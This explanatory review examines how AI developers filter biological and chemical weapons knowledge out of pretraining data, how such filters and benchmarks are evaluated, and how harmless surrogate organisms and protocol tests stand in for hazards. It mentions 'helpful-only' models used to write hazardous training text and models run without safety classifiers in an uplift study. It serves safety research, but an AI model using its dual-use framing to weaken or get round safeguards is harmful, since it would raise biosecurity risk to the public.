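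The web documents in the test do not settle the question, because the team took them all from documents that the blocklist had already caught. Any benign documents among them therefore had to lower the blocklist's precision, and any proxy documents had to raise its recall. The small increase in recall, from 98.02% to 98.21%, comes entirely from these proxy documents.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision or recall on the real training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on the proxy questions. Those scores are reasonable evidence that the filter caught what the questions cover, but they don't measure precision, and the team acknowledges that false positives were probably common.

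If the web documents Llama labeled were typical of those the blocklist caught, the blocklist's precision on the pretraining data was roughly 11%. Of the 34.5 million documents it removed from that data, about 30.6 million would not have qualified even as proxies. Some of Llama's labels are wrong, so the true figure could be quite different, but Llama would have to have mislabeled a very large number of documents for most of the removals to be correct.

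### Oil prices, basketball and Crohn's disease

The team published twelve documents that the weak filter had removed from the later-stage data, two picked at random from each of six groups of sources. None of them is about making weapons, though each contained at least two listed terms and then scored above 0.0105.

One false positive is a news report on oil prices and traders' worries that a new COVID variant would reduce demand. Another is a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled after the first day because of the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues name non-technical writing about COVID as a common source of false positives, especially documents on the pandemic's economic and social effects.

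They had tried to prevent this. When they asked Llama for keywords, they told it to leave out words that the pandemic had made common, such as "covid", "coronavirus" and "lockdown". The plural "coronaviruses" still appears in their sample of the blocklist. Their later instruction to lean towards flagging COVID text applied only to technical text, and neither the oil report nor the basketball article is technical. The classifier was probably trained on so many hazardous examples about COVID that it learned to score any text on the subject slightly higher, which was enough to pass such a low threshold.

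A different problem is that the filter removed ordinary medical documents whose vocabulary is close to that of the proxy papers. One was the abstract of a review on whether bacterial or viral infections help cause Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Two others were a study of blood samples from patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics.

Some of the removals are hard to explain. The filter deleted a StackExchange question about protecting commercial software from people who want to copy how it works, even though the classifier's training data included thousands of computer security texts labeled benign. It also deleted a set of English sentences with French translations, one of which was about drought monitoring. The team suspects that the translations caused the error, since the classifier was trained only on English text. The same weakness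 could let hazardous material through, since a page in another language might contain none of the English terms on the blocklist.

Twelve documents cannot show how common each kind of mistake is, especially since the team chose two from each group even though most of the deleted documents came from scientific papers and the general web. The absence of weapons material in the sample also doesn't prove much. A random sample of twelve would contain no hazardous documents about 7% of the time if a fifth of all removed documents were hazardous (0.8¹²), and 89% of the time if 1% were.

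### How many removals could be hazardous?

If hazardous documents are much rarer than removed ones, most of what the filter removes must be harmless. The filter removed 8.42% of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. Nobody knows how many of the pretraining documents were hazardous, but suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 was, or about 410,000. Even if the filter caught all of them, they would make up only about 1.2% of what it removed, and the other 98.8% would be harmless.

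The general rule is that the hazardous share of the removed documents can be no greater than

(share of the corpus that is hazardous) / (share of the corpus removed).

Under the same assumption, a narrower filter that removes 0.94% of the documents has a higher ceiling, 10.6%. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the broad filter's ceiling would be about 0.012%, or roughly one in 8,400 removed documents.

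A filter can still be worth using if only a small share of the documents it removes are dangerous, since a developer who fears a single dangerous document might accept losing thousands of harmless ones. In that case, though, most of the filter's effect on the model's knowledge is a side effect. Whether that matters depends on what the harmless documents would have taught the model.

The version of the paper published in 2026 gives some further evidence about what the pile contains. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on the 80,000 later-stage documents with the highest classifier scores and found that models learned less of the tested material from these documents than from an equal amount of text in the proxy papers.

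### The fields that nobody tested

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. In a blog post for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues write that this surprised them because the blocklist removed around a tenth of the data. They took it as a sign that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

The strength of that conclusion depends on the tests. The three tests involved answering questions about everyday physical objects, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A model could lose most of its knowledge of hepatitis without scoring any worse on them.

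The fourth test, MMLU, is closer to the material that the filter removed. It consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the team reported separate results for two groups of subjects. One group contained 53 subjects with little connection to the filtered material. The other was meant to measure knowledge of harmless biology that a model should keep, and it contained only high-school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because they overlap too much with the subjects of the WMDP questions.

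The reason is partly sound. If the aim is to remove certain knowledge, a lower score on questions about it shows success rather than damage. But MMLU's virology questions cover introductory, green-level material, and virology was the subject that Li and colleagues' unlearning had damaged most. The team therefore had no separate measure of the loss in the field where a loss was most likely.

An average over all the subjects would not reveal it either. If virology fell by 20 percentage points and nothing else changed, the average of 57 equally weighted subjects would fall by about a third of a point. Averaging would also obscure a drop in MMLU's medical subjects, though less, because they are among the 53 and their scores are averaged with those for law, history and philosophy.

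The study includes no tests for many other fields close to the proxy. The removed scientific papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology, and the sample of blocklist terms points to vaccines, immunology and disease monitoring. People who work in these fields are among those most likely to need a model's help during an outbreak. The missing documents may have done them little harm, since the filters left many biology papers in place. In the later-stage data, the team also replaced what the weak filter deleted with documents that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of science stayed about the same. The mix of subjects could still change, however, and a model could gain plant biology while losing epidemiology.

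O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also restore some of the lost knowledge by giving trusted users a model with access to a database of dual-use material. The filtered models could still answer questions about a text they were given, so a vaccine researcher with this access would lose little. This works only if the company runs the model on its own computers, where it can control who sees the database, but the team was mainly interested in models that anyone can download and alter.

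### Better classifiers and better definitions

In the 2025 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues don't see false positives as an inherent limit of data filtering. They expect that making the filters more accurate "is a tractable engineering problem". Their blog post adds that better filters should be able to remove far less data and work even better.

This is convincing for the oil report and the basketball article. Nobody involved wanted to remove them, a person could sort them correctly in seconds, and a classifier with more examples of ordinary writing about COVID would probably learn to do the same. The team had deliberately kept its filters simple and done little tuning. A small change, setting the threshold to 0.5, also saved most of the deleted documents, although its effect on the proxy knowledge is unknown.

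The reply is much weaker for the Crohn's disease review or a paper on vaccines. Calling the removal of such a document a mistake requires knowing what the filter should have done with it, and the labels are not always right about that. A classifier that reproduced Li and colleagues' labels perfectly would have 100% precision and recall against those labels. It would still remove a harmless vaccine paper if a question writer had once found the paper useful, and it could still pass a dangerous text of a kind that no question writer had read.

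O'Brien and colleagues write that a real deployment needs precise boundaries between what is acceptable and what is not, and that attempts to draw them usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They add, "We do not confront this challenge here", and explain that they took performance on WMDP's biology questions as their target. That was a reasonable choice for an experiment on whether filtering can work at all, because it gave them a fixed target that others could check. A developer who used the same pipeline for a real product would also be adopting that target.

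Outsiders can only partly help improve the filter. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, and could be fairly open because the proxy knowledge is, in their words, "not unsafe in itself". But they withheld the removed documents as a precaution, along with the criteria in their prompts. Anyone who wants to count the vaccine papers among the 34.5 million removed documents would have to rebuild the filter first.

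## What happens when a language model writes the dangerous examples?

Chen and colleagues wanted to filter out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, who could start from papers that already had labels, they had no labelled documents on which to compare their classifiers, so they used a language model to write some.

### Documents written to order

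The team generated harmful documents by putting WMDP questions to a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. The team generated harmless documents by putting chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each answer became a document, and its label depended only on which test the question came from, so no expert had to read it.

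Using a language model is much cheaper than hiring experts, and a developer who changes the hazard definition can quickly generate a new set. But the information hazard remains. WMDP's reviewers screened the questions but not the model's answers, and a helpful-only model may give more dangerous detail than a question asks for. The developer then has to secure a sorted and labelled collection of text on weapons topics.

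### Five kinds of classifier

The team compared five kinds of classifier, some of them in more than one version.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained further on labelled harmful and harmless text, gives a score | Low enough for the whole corpus |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the document with a set of written rules and flags violations | Too high for the whole corpus |
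| Loss-based | Two models try to predict the text, and the classifier compares how well they do | High, because it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Bag-of-words | A simple program weighs the words and pairs of adjacent words, ignoring the order of the rest | Far below the small language model |
| Named-entity matching | A program counts listed names in proportion to the document's length | Lowest |

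For details of the fine-tuned kind, Chen and colleagues refer readers to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which built filters for the text going into and out of a chatbot. A model also wrote the training examples for these filters. This helpful-only model used a constitution to write queries covering each category in the rules, then harmful and harmless responses to every query. The researchers then altered the examples to make them more varied.

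The loss-based classifier compares the perplexity of an ordinary model with that of a "canary" model, which specialises in hazardous text because it has had extra training on such text or has harmful documents in its prompt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Suppose an ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on a recipe for pecan pie, and a model trained on nut recipes has a perplexity of 12. The gap suggests that the recipe contains nuts. On a bus timetable, both models might have a perplexity of 30, so the classifier would not flag it.

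Named-entity matching resembles O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, but it uses the density of listed names instead of a fixed minimum of two. This avoids the blocklist's bias against long documents.

### A narrow lead on synthetic documents

The team ranked the classifiers by F1, a single number that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is close to the ordinary average of precision and recall when the two are similar, and lower when they differ. In the earlier nut example, the higher threshold gave a precision of 95% and a recall of 57%. Their average is 0.76, but F1 is 0.71. The lower threshold, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, has an F1 of 0.82. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it doesn't suit a developer who thinks missing a hazardous document is much worse than losing a harmless one.

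The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier had 0.94. This small difference would amount to about four documents on a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless documents. The team did not calculate F1 for named-entity matching because they had designed it to catch only certain hazards.

### The ranking on real text

Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, the team built three filters around the fine-tuned classifier. One used it alone, another added the prompted classifier as a second step, and the last ran named-entity matching alongside it. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and compared their accuracy on WMDP:

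relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%).

A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and a lower score means the model lost some of the tested knowledge. The fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the score. Adding named-entity matching brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names. Adding the prompted classifier, which had performed best on the synthetic documents, removed the benefit, raising the score to slightly above 1.

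A filter could increase hazardous knowledge through the text that replaces what it removes. Chen and colleagues kept the two training sets the same size by drawing the filtered one from a larger pool, so other text replaced whatever the filter removed. If the second step cleared most of the documents that the first had flagged, the model could have learned as much from the replacements as it lost. A slight rise could also be chance.

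The team suggests two reasons for the reversal. One is that real pretraining documents differ from synthetic ones, so a classifier can do well on synthetic documents but badly on real ones. The other is that harm is too nuanced to specify easily in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn from labelled examples. A rule against nut recipes, for instance, may not make clear whether satay sauce counts, but a few labelled satay recipes would.

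The second reason is less convincing if the fine-tuned classifier learned from examples like those *Constitutional Classifiers* describes. A model wrote those examples by following written rules, so any nuance in them came from the rules or from the model's own idea of harm. Fine-tuning could still help by showing the classifier many concrete cases, but the examples would contain no expert judgement that the rules lacked.

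Another possible reason, which the team does not discuss, is that WMDP is itself a proxy. The prompted classifier may have followed its rules well and cleared specialist papers that contain nothing the rules forbid but still help a model answer WMDP questions. The two-step filter would then look useless on WMDP even if it removed the most dangerous documents. Reading a sample of the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed would help decide between these explanations, without anyone having to write hazardous text.

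### A cut of one third

The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered the model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew about 12 answers in every 100 before filtering and about 8 afterwards.

Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points, so the cut could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The effect is real, but "a third" is approximate. The team also tried several thresholds and highlighted this one, which may make the result look slightly better than if they had fixed the threshold in advance.

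Natural science was the harmless subject most at risk, and the researchers measured it with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the chosen threshold, they saw no significant loss in natural science, prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole, although the mathematics results were noisy. For prose and code they measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts such text but not whether it can answer questions about it.

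### What the documents inherit

The synthetic documents can only cover topics in the WMDP questions. WMDP has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so neither the F1 scores nor the final accuracy provides much evidence about two of the four kinds of weapon the filter was meant for. The documents also have the gaps that Li and colleagues left on purpose, and the final test cannot detect them because it uses the same questions.

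The two classes also differ in how advanced they are. The harmful documents answer specialist questions, while the harmless ones answer questions from general science exams. A classifier could do well on this test by separating advanced material from introductory material, without detecting danger. The test largely lacks the cases that matter most to a filter, such as an advanced paper on vaccines.

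A set of answers to exam questions also lacks other common kinds of web page, such as news reports. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trained a classifier to find harmful text on the web and tested it on real pages, where it reached an F1 of 85%. Most of its false positives were pages that reported on harm, a weakness that a test on exam answers could not have exposed.

Answers to questions also stay on topic from beginning to end, whereas a web document may include menus, advertisements and comments, or be a long thesis with only one hazardous paragraph. A classifier that easily recognises a page devoted to a hazard could miss that paragraph.

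The writing model's style can also affect the result. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for chatbot safety, reports that synthetic prompts often look "too clean" because they are grammatically uniform and overly explicit. A classifier trained on them learns the signs of machine writing instead of the safety policy. In Chen and colleagues' test set, one version of the model wrote the harmful documents and another wrote the harmless ones. A classifier trained on such a set could learn to tell the two versions apart.

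In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much style affects three classifiers that select educational text for pretraining. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from one widely used classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the other two rose by more. Between 5% and 7% of the documents passed a threshold that they had failed before the rewrite. These classifiers score educational value, not danger, and were trained on labels from a large language model. A hazard classifier trained on tidy, textbook-like answers might similarly flag an encyclopedia entry but miss a badly written forum post with the same content.

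The labels were part of the problem. When people rated 100 of the documents using the same written criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

Models also make stranger mistakes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked several small models to rate the danger of web pages from 0 to 5. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure", apparently because the article jokingly described the sun as a ball of fire. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets, citing illegal activity.

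A model that writes documents can also make factual errors. GPT-4 got 18% of WMDP's biology questions wrong, and a model with a similar error rate would write many "harmful" documents based on wrong answers. Some of these errors may matter little, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, reports that filtering can be robust to noisy labels. But while random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, a model that misjudges one kind of page will probably do so every time.

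### Do synthetic scores predict real ones?

Research on search engines suggests that synthetic tests are more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring how well each one performs. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a test collection of 82 queries, 31 of them written by language models, with relevance ratings from people and GPT-4. Search systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries, and GPT-4 rated results more generously than people did, but the systems still ranked in a fairly similar order.

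GPT-4 also slightly favoured systems built on GPT-4, though only on one of the two measures of search quality. The same bias could have affected Chen and colleagues' ranking, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the test documents and ran the prompted classifier. If the model wrongly classed some detail as dangerous, it could have put that detail in a harmful document and later flagged the document because of it. The fine-tuned classifier used a different, much smaller model. The prompted classifier led by only 0.02, which such a bias could explain.

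*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found a similar pattern in systems that look up documents before answering a question. Synthetic and human-written tests mostly agreed on the best retrieval settings when every system used the same language model, but disagreed substantially when the systems used different models, possibly because the synthetic questions were simpler and favoured the style of the model that wrote them. Synthetic documents may therefore be adequate for tuning one classifier but less reliable for choosing between classifiers built on different models.

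*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit that provides the clearest check on real text. Minder and colleagues scored a pretraining corpus for harm with a classifier released by Maini and colleagues. That classifier had been trained on text, mostly from the real web, labeled by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its developers had tested it against more labels from the same model. Minder and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest danger score, 5.

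Only 2.7% received a 5 again, and 61% received a 0 or 1. Typical false alarms included source code, spam, web domain ownership records, and chemical safety data sheets. The safety data sheets matter for weapons filters because they name dangerous substances to protect the people who handle them.

This striking result may not accurately measure how badly model-made labels fail. The auditor was also a model, and no one reports checking its ratings against human ones. About 36% of the documents scored from 2 to 4, so they were not entirely harmless. The developers had also weighted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as other errors in training, because they preferred false alarms to misses.

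A classifier's precision would be lower on the web than on a balanced test even if its error rates stayed the same, because harmful documents are much rarer there. Suppose a classifier flags 96% of harmful documents and 4% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision, recall and F1 are all 96%. On web text where one document in 1,000 is harmful, its precision is about 2.3%. An F1 score from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to what a pretraining filter removes, whether a person or a language model wrote the examples.

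### Getting more from cheap examples

Synthetic examples work well as training data in some fields. *RadAnnotate* (2026) trained identical classifiers on real and synthetic radiology reports, and those trained only on synthetic reports usually scored within one or two F1 points of those trained on real ones. But radiology reports are much more alike than web pages, and the model that wrote the synthetic reports had real ones to imitate. Adding synthetic reports to the real ones slightly lowered performance on three of the four categories.

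Chen and colleagues' experiment is also more encouraging about using synthetic examples to train filters than to test them. Their fine-tuned classifier probably learned from model-written examples, and it still reduced hazardous knowledge. But scores on synthetic documents failed to identify the best filter.

Specifiers can make synthetic examples more realistic without collecting hazardous text. *HaloGuard 1.0* bases each prompt, harmful or harmless, on the length, tone and vocabulary of real ones, so that style gives no clue to the label. Synthetic examples for a weapons filter could borrow the style of ordinary forum posts and lecture notes. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they had proxy papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Specifiers can also check whether the label has leaked into the text. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) proposes hiding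 category names in synthetic patents and testing whether a classifier can still sort the patents.

Another option is to have several models write the test documents. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on text from one model and tested them on text from up to five others. Across 33 combinations of language and task, this method identified the best model for writing training data 20 times, while choosing the largest model did so 12 times. When the method chose wrongly, the loss in performance was usually small. It might correct for one model's habits, but not for habits that all the models share. For weapons, it would also require several helpful-only models and several more collections of hazardous text.

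None of these methods replaces reading real documents. Chen and colleagues manually reviewed flagged samples, which is better evidence about precision than an F1 score on synthetic text, but they did not say how many samples they read. If they read fifty and all were correctly flagged, an error rate above about 6% would be unlikely, but five correctly flagged samples would rule out very little. Checking for missed documents takes far more reading. If one in 10,000 of the documents that pass the filter is hazardous, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

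A method that may eventually replace filtering depends on the same labels. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. It describes experiments in which text on a subject such as virology changed only a separate module of the model, which the developer could later keep or delete. Anthropic has not used this method in its production models. The developer still has to decide which text belongs in the module, but a mistake would do less harm. If a classifier wrongly sends a harmless vaccine paper to the virology module, a trusted laboratory can still use a version of the model that learned from it.

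## Do questions about harmless organisms capture knowledge of dangerous ones?

WMDP's biology questions are less dangerous than the knowledge they stand in for, but many still concern worrying viruses, which is why they needed so much review. Someone defining the hazard could avoid most of that review by asking about baker's yeast or the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that students grow in class. Anyone can publish such questions. But they are useful as proxies only if a model that does badly on them also knows little about organisms that could cause an epidemic.

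Whether questions about harmless organisms capture knowledge of dangerous ones depends on what the questions test. Work with microbes draws on general laboratory technique, facts about the particular organism, hands-on skill, and the ability to plan an experiment and connect its steps. These carry over from one organism to another to very different degrees.

### From yeast to something else

General technique includes keeping a culture free of contamination, diluting a sample and counting cells. Someone who has learned these skills with yeast can use them with many other microbes after a few adjustments. A model that cannot explain why mould has appeared on a plate of yeast is therefore unlikely to be much help with contamination in any other culture. As with other precursors, an evaluator can learn much less from a high score, because every competent biology student knows this material.

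Facts about one organism are a poor guide to another, even a close relative. Baker's yeast thrives in a warm kitchen, while lager yeast, a close relative, ferments best at around 10 °C. Related organisms share some traits, so knowing about one helps somewhat with the other, but a model could answer every question about baker's yeast correctly and still get the temperature for lager wrong.

Hands-on skill carries over well from one organism to another, so practice with yeast makes a person better at handling the next organism. However, this skill is hard to test in writing. A written question can test whether someone knows what a healthy culture looks like, but not whether they would recognise one under a microscope, or whether a language model could coach a beginner to do so.

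Planning means choosing the order of the steps, knowing what to check before going on, and working out which step failed. Much of this is general reasoning, so a model that can plan a week of yeast experiments can probably draft a plausible plan for another microbe. But a plan works only if every step does. If a yeast plan has ten steps and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole plan right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If one step of the same plan for another microbe depends on a fact that the model has only a 20% chance of knowing, the figure drops to about 8% (0.9⁹ × 0.2), so a test on yeast would overestimate the model's chance of success.

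A pretraining filter is least effective at limiting how well a model plans, because the model can learn planning from cookery, engineering and software manuals as well as from biology.

### Too much biology and too little hazard

Suppose the recipe publisher now wants a model that cannot explain how to brew lager, but the publisher may write only about bread. Bread and lager share techniques, such as handling yeast, cleaning equipment and weighing ingredients, so the publisher defines the hazard by those techniques. In the collection, 1,000 documents explain them, including 40 about lager. Another 60 documents about lager give only strains, temperatures and times, because their readers already know how to handle yeast.

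A classifier that recognised the shared techniques perfectly would remove the 1,000 documents. Its precision for lager would be 40/1,000, or 4%, and its recall 40/100, or 40%. The publisher would lose 960 harmless documents and keep 60 of the 100 it wanted to remove. Improving the classifier would not help, because it already applies the definition perfectly. Adding facts about bread to the definition would remove more documents about bread and hardly any more about lager.

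Both errors come from the same overlap. Precision is low because far more people write about technique than about lager, and recall is low because specialists leave out what their readers already know. The 60 remaining documents are probably also the most useful to a skilled baker.

The filter would have to remove every trace of yeast-handling technique to leave a model unable to use those 60 documents, and that technique is in textbooks and on thousands of hobby sites. The person asking may also know the technique already, in which case they need the specific facts from the model.

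Real definitions of biological hazards include many techniques that are also used with harmless organisms. O'Brien and colleagues describe the WMDP biology questions as covering dual-use biological processes and laboratory techniques. Their example of a blocked term is "pathogen", which also appears in harmless text such as leaflets on washing hands. Their proxies concern much more specialised biology than yeast, so both errors should be smaller than in the lager example. However, a large share of the documents they removed were harmless, which is the result the first error would produce.

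### Stand-ins for Ebola

Microbiologists have long used harmless organisms to stand in for dangerous ones. A food company that wants to know whether its process kills *Salmonella* cannot bring *Salmonella* into the factory, so it treats a harmless bacterium and counts the survivors. Sinclair, Rose and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for selection of surrogates used to study the fate and control of pathogens in the environment*, define a surrogate as an organism, particle or substance that researchers use to study what happens to a pathogen in a specific environment. Their method is to describe the planned experiment in detail and then rank the attributes that matter for it. Size might matter for a water filter, and resistance to chlorine might matter for chlorinated water. They warn that a surrogate will distort estimates of what is safe if it makes the pathogen look tougher or weaker than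 it is.

Gallandat and Lantagne (2017), in *Selection of a Biosafety Level 1 (BSL-1) surrogate to evaluate surface disinfection*, used a framework by Sinclair and colleagues to find a stand-in for the Ebola virus in tests of bleach on steel surfaces. Only laboratories with the highest containment can work with Ebola. One had already measured how quickly bleach destroyed it, so Gallandat and Lantagne repeated that experiment with four bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people.

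The results are in log reductions, each of which is a tenfold drop. In the original experiment, five minutes in the stronger of two bleach solutions reduced Ebola by more than 6.6 logs, leaving fewer than one infectious particle in about four million.

| Bacteriophage | Resemblance to Ebola | Result with the stronger bleach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS2 | Genome of single-stranded RNA | 3.4 logs after 10 minutes | Too tough |
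| M13 | Thread-like shape | 3.5 logs after 10 minutes | Too tough |
| Phi6 | Outer envelope | 4.1 logs after 5 minutes, undetectable after 10 | Slightly tougher, suitable |
| PR772 | None of these, but contains a fatty layer | More than 4.8 logs after 1 minute | Too weak |

Resemblance was a poor guide to which virus could substitute for Ebola. M13 looks most like Ebola but survived far too well. From structure alone, Gallandat and Lantagne would have expected PR772 to be tougher than Phi6, but it was much weaker. Earlier studies in liquid had also suggested it was weaker. The ranking also depended on the conditions. With the weaker bleach, all four viruses behaved much alike, and any of them would have been an acceptable substitute.

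They ran the experiment only once for each virus, in triplicate, and the air in their laboratory was drier than in the original one. They therefore recommend Phi6 for tests of chlorine on surfaces but say their data do not support using it as a stand-in for Ebola under other conditions.

Other researchers have used Phi6 to stand in for different viruses, with mixed results. Pitol (2023), in *Persistence of SARS-CoV-2 and its surrogate bacteriophage Phi6 on surfaces*, found that Phi6 may overestimate how long the COVID virus stays infectious on surfaces and in water. The *Review of factors affecting virus inactivation in aerosols and droplets* cites an experiment in which a seasonal influenza virus was a better stand-in for the COVID virus than Phi6. The review also notes that few studies have compared Phi6 or MS2 directly with the pathogens they represent.

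Food scientists report the same gap between use and validation. *Identifying Suitable Listeria innocua Strains as Surrogates for Listeria monocytogenes* notes that many experiments have used *L. innocua*, a harmless bacterium, in place of its dangerous relative *L. monocytogenes*, but that few researchers have validated their strains and no strain is a perfect match. *Improving the utility of surrogates intended for foodborne pathogen preventive control validations*, a systematic review of 59 comparisons between surrogates and pathogens, found inconsistent methods and too little statistical detail about how the two were related.

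A surrogate that is valid for one property can also fail for another in the same factory. *Enterococcus faecium* became a common stand-in for *Salmonella* because of its resistance to heat, but wiping down a milk-powder line depends on how readily bacteria move from one surface to another. In *A simulation model to quantify the efficacy of dry cleaning interventions*, the stand-in that behaved most like *Salmonella* changed with the cleaning scenario.

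Anyone who claims that yeast is a good proxy for a dangerous organism should have to say in what respect. Yeast may be a good proxy for sterile technique but useless for growth conditions.

The disinfection studies also suggest that a filter's proxy should be knowledge that survives filtering slightly better than the hazardous knowledge does. Gallandat and Lantagne likewise wanted a virus slightly tougher than Ebola, so that bleach strong enough to destroy the stand-in would destroy Ebola too. General technique is like MS2, because it appears in so many documents that a filter would have to remove much of biology before a model lost it. An obscure fact about a harmless microbe is like PR772, because it can disappear from the training data while the hazard stays in. Identifying proxies between these two extremes requires at least one measurement of the hazardous knowledge itself.

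### Finding the mistake in a protocol

Several tests of language models already use harmless laboratory procedures. Most give the model a protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, and ask what has gone wrong. A similar test in cooking would give the model a bread recipe altered to say that the yeast goes into boiling water, tell it that the loaf came out flat, and ask which step to change.

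LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tasks, includes a test of this kind called ProtocolQA. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a Meta model for writing code, describes its 82 multiple-choice questions. Each presents a published protocol with individual steps altered or deleted, and the model must choose the change that would fix the resulting problem. With so few questions, a model's score is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. BioLP-bench, also from 2024, puts a critical mistake into a protocol, and the model must identify the step responsible.

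The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to the hazard. It tests practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A model must pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Marking statements at random succeeds one time in 16 when there are four statements and one time in 1,024 when there are ten. The leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

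SecureBio's companion test covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Its questions involve the same sort of laboratory work, so comparing a model's scores on the two tests gives a rough check on how well knowledge of technique carries over. Similar scores would be weaker evidence than they seem, because larger models tend to be better at everything. Models that are good at French are usually good at chemistry too, but filtering French out of the training data would probably not remove their knowledge of chemistry. To learn whether removing one kind of knowledge also removes another, researchers have to remove the first and test for both.

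The tests published in 2026 are more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026) replaces many of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions with open ones and requires models to work from files or search for sources. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the task. According to *K-Bench* (2026), *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) draws its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols rather than inventing them.

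*LabCompiler* (2026) shows that a harmless test can be large. It has 2,000 altered protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of defect: a wrong quantity or ingredient, a missing step, a contradiction between steps, and an ambiguous instruction. A second set contains real mistakes from protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, with corrections by experts. This second set is a useful check because a model might learn to spot signs of deliberate alteration in the first.

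| Test | What the model must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Choose the change that repairs an altered protocol | Open-ended help; any focus on dangerous organisms |
| BioLP-bench | Find the step with the critical mistake | Planning a project from the beginning |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mark every correct statement about a failed experiment | Explicitly hazardous material; a complete route to misuse |
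| Human-pathogen test | The same, for organisms of concern | Carrying out the work; joining the steps |
| *LABBench2* | Answer openly, using files and searches | Any focus on dangerous organisms; work at the bench |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Adapt a protocol as a scientist did | Harmful goals |
| *LabCompiler* | Find and correct defects | Facts about particular dangerous organisms |

Most of these tests were designed to measure usefulness to scientists, so the limitation in the last column is not a flaw for that purpose. Leaving out dangerous organisms also makes the questions easier to share. The limitation becomes a problem when a safety team reads the score as a measure of danger. All of these tests are also written, so they can't directly test hands-on laboratory skill, whichever organisms they ask about.

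### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether good written answers help beginners do real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The judges did not know who had used a model.

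The participants worked on five tasks:

- measuring out a yellow dye accurately with a pipette
- keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth
- assembling two pieces of DNA
- producing a virus of the kind that carries genes in gene therapy, here one that makes cells glow green
- measuring an amount of RNA

Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

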